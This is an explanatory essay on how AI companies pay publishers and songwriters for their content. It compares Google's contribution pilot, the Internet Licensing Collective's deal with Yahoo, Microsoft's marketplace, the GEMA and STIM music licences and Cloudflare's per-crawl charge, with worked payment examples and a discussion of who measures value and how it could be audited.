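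Each developer would also prefer that its competitors pay for that work. If one developer's royalties keep a newspaper in business, rival developers that scrape the newspaper's site also benefit. Farchy and Blain mainly recommend a voluntary marketplace where collecting societies, publishers and producers would offer their catalogues together. They also suggest exploring a tax on AI companies' revenue, with the money reserved for new creative work. A tax would make every developer contribute without anyone measuring what each work added to a model.

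## Payment schemes now in use for publishers and songwriters

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft have each started a scheme that pays publishers according to how AI products use their work. All three mainly pay for grounding. The closest examples for training are in music, where the songwriters' collecting societies STIM (Sweden) and GEMA (Germany) offer licences to AI companies.

### Google's contribution pilot

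Google has mostly avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI signed with news publishers, and has instead been testing an "AI contribution pilot" (Davies and Guaglione, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, September 2026). Google pays when it judges that a publisher's content contributed significantly to an answer in its Gemini chatbot or in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the two AI features of its search engine. Participating publishers see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, with no explanation of how Google calculated it. They can leave at any time.

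*Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a Google help document that counts a page as contributing to an answer only if it influences the answer while the model is generating it. The publisher earns nothing if Google only links to the page or uses it afterwards to confirm a fact.

Google hasn't published its formula. An obvious method would be to generate the answer with and without the page and compare the two. Any method like that favours unusual pages. Suppose someone asks about a new video game, and Google finds the only interview with its designer and five articles that all give the release date. Removing the interview makes the answer worse, but removing just one of the articles doesn't change it, so the interview earns money and the articles earn nothing, even though the answer needed one of them.

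The reported payments fit the leave-one-out problem discussed earlier. In *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), publishers said that subjects with keen niche interest and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more.

The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* gave the first figures for these payments, and Schwartz (2026) quotes the main ones in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*. One publisher that joined early earns more than $1m a year, and one that joined a few months before the report had earned $50,000 to $60,000. Some smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue, so a site that sells $2m of advertising a year would get less than $2,000.

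Some participants hope to learn what content is most useful to Google's AI and adapt theirs to match. A publisher could, for example, fill its site with pages on thinly covered subjects, whether or not readers wanted them. But the publisher would learn slowly, because one monthly figure for a site with thousands of pages doesn't show which pages earned the money.

### The Internet Licensing Collective

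More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026, according to the press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). The collective, previously called the RSL Collective, is a nonprofit run by publishers. Its first licensee, Yahoo, pays to use members' content for grounding the answers of its AI search engine, Scout. Google's pilot also pays for grounding.

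Yahoo pays one blanket fee for everything in the collection. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026), the Collective's co-founder Doug Leeds declined to give the amount but said it depends on "demand-side revenue". The percentage also rises with the licensee's revenue. If the rate were 5% for a start-up with $1m of revenue and 15% for a company with $100m, the start-up would pay $50,000 and the larger company $15m, or 300 times as much. Leeds argues that charging smaller companies a lower rate lets new ones enter the market.

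The definition of revenue matters at least as much as the rate, because Yahoo's whole search business would be a much larger base than the advertising shown next to Scout's answers.

The Collective then divides the fee among its members by how Yahoo used their content. The main factors include whether the AI product used the content for grounding, retrieved it or displayed it, and whether it credited the publisher (Deck 2026, excerpting Guaglione's article for Nieman Lab). A publisher might earn less when its content is used to check a fact than when it is used more substantially.

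Suppose a month's pool is $90,000 and the Collective gives a displayed passage a weight of 1, a retrieved page 0.5 and a fact check 0.25 (invented weights). Publisher A has 1,000 displayed passages, B has 2,000 retrieved pages and C has 4,000 fact checks. Each has 1,000 points, so each gets $30,000. Under Google's rule, fact checks earn nothing, so A and B would get $45,000 each and C would get nothing.

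Leeds compares the system to Spotify, which pools its revenue and divides it according to how often people play each song. Unlike payment by marginal contribution, the system allows the Collective to pay for two pages that contain the same facts if Scout uses both, even though either would have been enough. This protects publishers whose coverage overlaps. But it could also pay a site that rewrites other people's reporting as much as the newspaper that did the reporting, if Scout used the rewritten version.

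A publisher could raise its share by asking Scout thousands of questions that its pages answer, just as the painter could raise hers by generating thousands of pictures in her own style. The other publishers would bear the loss, so the Collective has more reason than Yahoo to look for such fraud.

On the day of the launch, the consulting firm Mather Economics published an estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. Its model starts from the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and uses scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's loss to the amount of training data. Of these schemes, this comes closest to predicted uplift. However, like mixing laws, scaling laws can't set one publisher's share, and Yahoo's licence pays for answers rather than training. Mather also isn't neutral. Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*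 reports that the Collective had hired Mather's chief executive, Matt Lindsay, to develop a pricing structure.

### Microsoft's marketplace

Microsoft started its Publisher Content Marketplace with eight invited publishers, according to *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026). Publishers set minimum prices and AI companies decide whether to buy. Microsoft and its partners want the price to reflect "demonstrated value", mainly in answers to users' questions. A buyer that wanted to train on an article would presumably face a different price.

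Paul Bannister, the chief strategy officer of the media company Raptive, told Digiday that a price by value should depend on how much the content contributed to an answer and on how much the question was worth to the platform. In effect:

payment = value of the question × content's share of the answer × share of revenue passed on

Suppose a page supplies 20% of an answer and the platform passes on 30% of revenue. If the question is about investments and earns the platform 50 cents, the publisher gets 3 cents. If it is about the most popular Pokémon and earns 1 cent, the publisher gets 0.06 cents. The first question pays the publisher 50 times more for the same contribution, and only the platform knows what each question earned.

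The price a publisher can get also depends on timing. An executive at one publisher described an annual feature that AI agents repeatedly try to copy during the first 24 hours. The publisher could get a good price on the first day but probably not on the second.

Microsoft's Nikhil Kolar said that the pricing was still "extremely complex". Microsoft was looking for something simpler, because a buyer can't predict its bill if every article and every use has its own price. A few price bands, such as one for sports results and another for investigations, would make bills predictable. But they would weaken the link between price and contribution, because an investigation that nobody asks about would cost as much as one used in thousands of answers.

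### Licences for songwriters

Songwriters have an advantage over the book authors in *Kadrey*, because collecting societies already manage many of their rights and can license a large catalogue in one contract. The descriptions of the two licences below come from GEMA's and STIM's announcements.

GEMA offered its licence to AI companies in September 2024. It asked for 30% of a provider's net income from a music generator, with a minimum payment even if that income was low. It also asked for a share of the money from later uses of the generated music, such as streaming or background music in shops.

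STIM launched its licence in September 2025. The first company to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets users make songs with AI. The licence combines upfront payments with a share of revenue and requires attribution software, initially from the company Sureel, that tries to trace each generated song back to the songs it drew on.

Both licences cover training, but neither bases its total on measured uplift. GEMA's 30% is an asking price. It applies to all the income from the generator, whereas the royalty in the model by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues applies only to the income attributed to one catalogue. A developer whose generator had €10m of net income would owe GEMA €3m, however much GEMA's songs improved the generator. The developer would probably also need permission from the record companies, because GEMA and STIM license compositions, not recordings. If the record companies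 also asked for 30%, the developer would owe 60% of its income before paying for computing.

STIM's attribution requirement matters more for dividing the money than for setting the total. Zhang and colleagues tested two attribution methods on audio, and both were barely better than chance at ranking artists. If the attribution software were no better, the individual shares would mostly be noise, though songwriters as a group would still get the same total.

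The societies' bargaining position also depends on the courts, because rulings against AI companies make unlicensed catalogues riskier to use. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA in its case against OpenAI over German song lyrics that ChatGPT's models had memorised. OpenAI could appeal the ruling.

### Against the flat deals

Prebid, an organisation best known for its open-source advertising-auction software, published a guide in November 2026 to how AI companies pay publishers. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the guide's four models: a charge for each page an AI company's crawler fetches, a charge for each permitted use, a share of revenue, and a direct deal. In the revenue-share model, the AI product splits the money according to its own measure of each publisher's contribution.

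| Arrangement | Reported amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct deal with News Corp | More than $250m over five years |
| Amazon's direct deal with *The New York Times* | About $20m a year |
| OpenAI's direct deal with People Inc. | At least $16m a year |
| Google's pilot, one early participant | More than $1m a year |
| Google's pilot, a more recent participant | $50,000–60,000 in a few months |
| Google's pilot, some smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |
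| Cloudflare's charge for crawlers, at the minimum price | $1,000 for a million pages |

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, lets publishers charge $0.001 or more each time a crawler fetches a page. At the minimum price, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to match News Corp's $50m.

The large publishers in the table would earn more under almost any scheme, so comparing payments as a share of revenue is fairer. OpenAI's payments equal about 0.6% of News Corp's annual revenue of about $8.5bn, and Amazon's equal a little under 1% of *The New York Times*'s 2024 revenue of about $2.6bn. Several small and midsize sites in Google's pilot receive payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, and an even smaller share of their total revenue. Relative to revenue, the direct deals pay at least six times as much as Google's pilot pays these sites.

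Negotiated fees also buy more. News Corp's contract covers training as well as display, while a small site in Google's pilot sells only grounding and keeps the right to leave. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap in payments comes from bargaining power. But a publisher choosing between a negotiated fee and a payment based on Google's measurement would probably take the fee if offered one.

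Most publishers never get that offer. OpenAI has signed about 35 publishers, by Price's count, and local, regional and non-English outlets are largely absent from the market. Unless they join a pilot or a collective, these publishers usually receive no payment.

### Who defines and measures value

An executive at a publisher in Google's pilot told The Information that Google appeared to be testing a deal in which it uses the content and decides what that content is worth. Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione call the pilot a "legal fig leaf" that Google might cite in court or before regulators without paying much.

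Pachal (2026) argues in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that buyers exist but publishers lack leverage. He considers the media writer Brian Morrissey's explanation that most content has close substitutes, since an AI company needs only one enchilada recipe. Pachal doubts that this fully explains the problem, because companies that scrape the web and resell the results have built a business estimated at $1bn a year. Their customers evidently pay for web content, but little of the money reaches the people who wrote it.

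The five schemes and Cloudflare's charge differ a good deal in who holds the numbers:

| Scheme | Pays for | Who sets the amount | What measures contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Grounding | Google | Google's unpublished method |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Grounding, in Yahoo's licence | The Collective and the licensee | Weights that the Collective chose with publishers |
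| Microsoft's marketplace | Mainly grounding | Publishers' minimum prices and buyers' choices | Not settled |
| STIM | Training | STIM and the licensee | Attribution software |
| GEMA | Training and later use | GEMA's tariff, if a developer accepts it | Nothing, for the total |
| Cloudflare's charge | Each page fetched | The publisher, if a crawler accepts it | Nothing |

Cloudflare's charge is the easiest to check, since every payment should match a request in the publisher's own server logs, but it is the worst measure of value. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because a company can fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is therefore moving towards payment per use. Google's method may follow contribution much more closely, but a publisher can't check it. A publisher that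 wants payment to follow contribution more closely will normally have to rely more on the buyer's records.

Google makes its case partly by citing its other payments. In *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson, a Google vice president, writes that the company pays more than 5,500 European publications to show their work in search, including in AI features, and has a separate AI programme with over 200 news publications. Google also offers controls that let websites refuse training and some kinds of grounding, and it describes the contribution pilot as an early test.

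Some of that defence is reasonable. A new pilot has to start with some measure, and there is no accepted one. Publishers have also said they would adapt their content to whatever Google rewards, so if Google published an exact formula, the web would soon fill with pages written to satisfy it. That is a reason to hide the formula from publishers, but not from an auditor who agreed to keep it confidential.

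The freedom to leave is worth less to a publisher if leaving means losing its place in Google's search results. Abu-Fadel notes that Britain's competition regulator has required Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features without losing ordinary search visibility. The European Commission is investigating similar questions. A publisher that can refuse without losing readers can hold out for higher payments.

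Gengrui Zhang, an engineer at Concordia University, proposes audits in *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Zhang wants developers to pay for training data each time a model uses what it learned, in proportion to an influence score. In Zhang's example, a user generates $10 of revenue and a provider with 20% influence gets $2. If the influence scores add up to 100%, this rule gives the providers all the revenue and leaves the developer nothing for computing or staff. A workable version would also need to set the share of revenue to pass on, which would bring back bargaining.

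Zhang describes three ways to keep the accounts. The developer could manage all the contracts itself, as Google does now. The developer and data providers could jointly maintain the databases, with auditing built in. All the parties could also run and audit the contracts together over a peer-to-peer network. Zhang also wants public institutions to audit AI companies, and researchers to build shared tests of attribution methods.

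The middle option looks the most practical for grounding. A developer could log which pages it gave the model for each answer, and an auditor could take a random sample of 1,000 answers that used one publisher's pages and generate them again without those pages. This would estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, the share of answers that the publisher's pages changed, and it needs no retraining. The auditor would have to generate each answer several times, because a language model's answers vary even when its input is the same.

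Auditing payments for training is much harder. An auditor can check that the developer applied the agreed influence method to the agreed data, but a correct calculation with a poor method still gives the wrong payment. An auditor also can't decide what "significant" should mean. The Collective handles that by letting publishers write the rules, which Leeds contrasts with a "black-box payment experiment". But large publishers could press for weights that favour well-known brands. The Collective also presumably needs Yahoo's records to know which pages Scout used.

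Zhang acknowledges the opposing views that fair use permits developers to train without paying and that a single licence fee is enough. Zhang also accepts, in the paper's abstract, that large-scale scraping may be lawful in some places. Developers there would have no commercial reason to accept an audit.

### From answers to training

Buyers' willingness to pay for grounding is a poor guide to what they would pay for training, because their alternatives differ. Pachal points out that nobody wants to build a system to pay for something that a court may soon declare free. In *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the US Department of Justice argued that training is fair use but accepted that some outputs reproducing original works may not be. Google makes a similar distinction. Digiday reports that the company will pay for controlled access, such as access to archives or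 private datasets, but not for learning from content. Google's policy paper, quoted by Press Gazette, describes deals for "specialised, non-public" content as the most likely to be sustainable.

The most valuable material also differs between the two uses. A report on last night's election is valuable for grounding because no existing model has trained on it, but it may lose most of its value within a day. A newspaper's archive from the 1990s may teach a model much about language and history but rarely appear in an answer. A publisher that judged what its archive adds in training by its income from Google could overestimate or underestimate it.

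Training may even reduce the payments for grounding. If a model has already learned the facts in an article, removing the article from an answer's sources changes the answer less, so any measure based on that change would show a smaller contribution. A publisher whose archive taught the model the most could then earn the least when the model looks things up. The Open Markets Institute, an American think tank that opposes monopolies, objects to treating training and retrieval as separate markets. Price summarises its argument that payments focused on retrieval miss much of what publishers contribute. The possible reduction in grounding payments is the strongest reason to think the institute is right.

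The music licences put a price on training, but that price is a percentage proposed by a society that represents the sellers. To find out whether 30% is more or less than the songs are worth, a developer would have to train a music generator with and without GEMA's repertoire and compare the income from each. Until someone does, Songfox's decision to sign shows only that one start-up preferred STIM's terms to its alternatives, which may have included a lawsuit.
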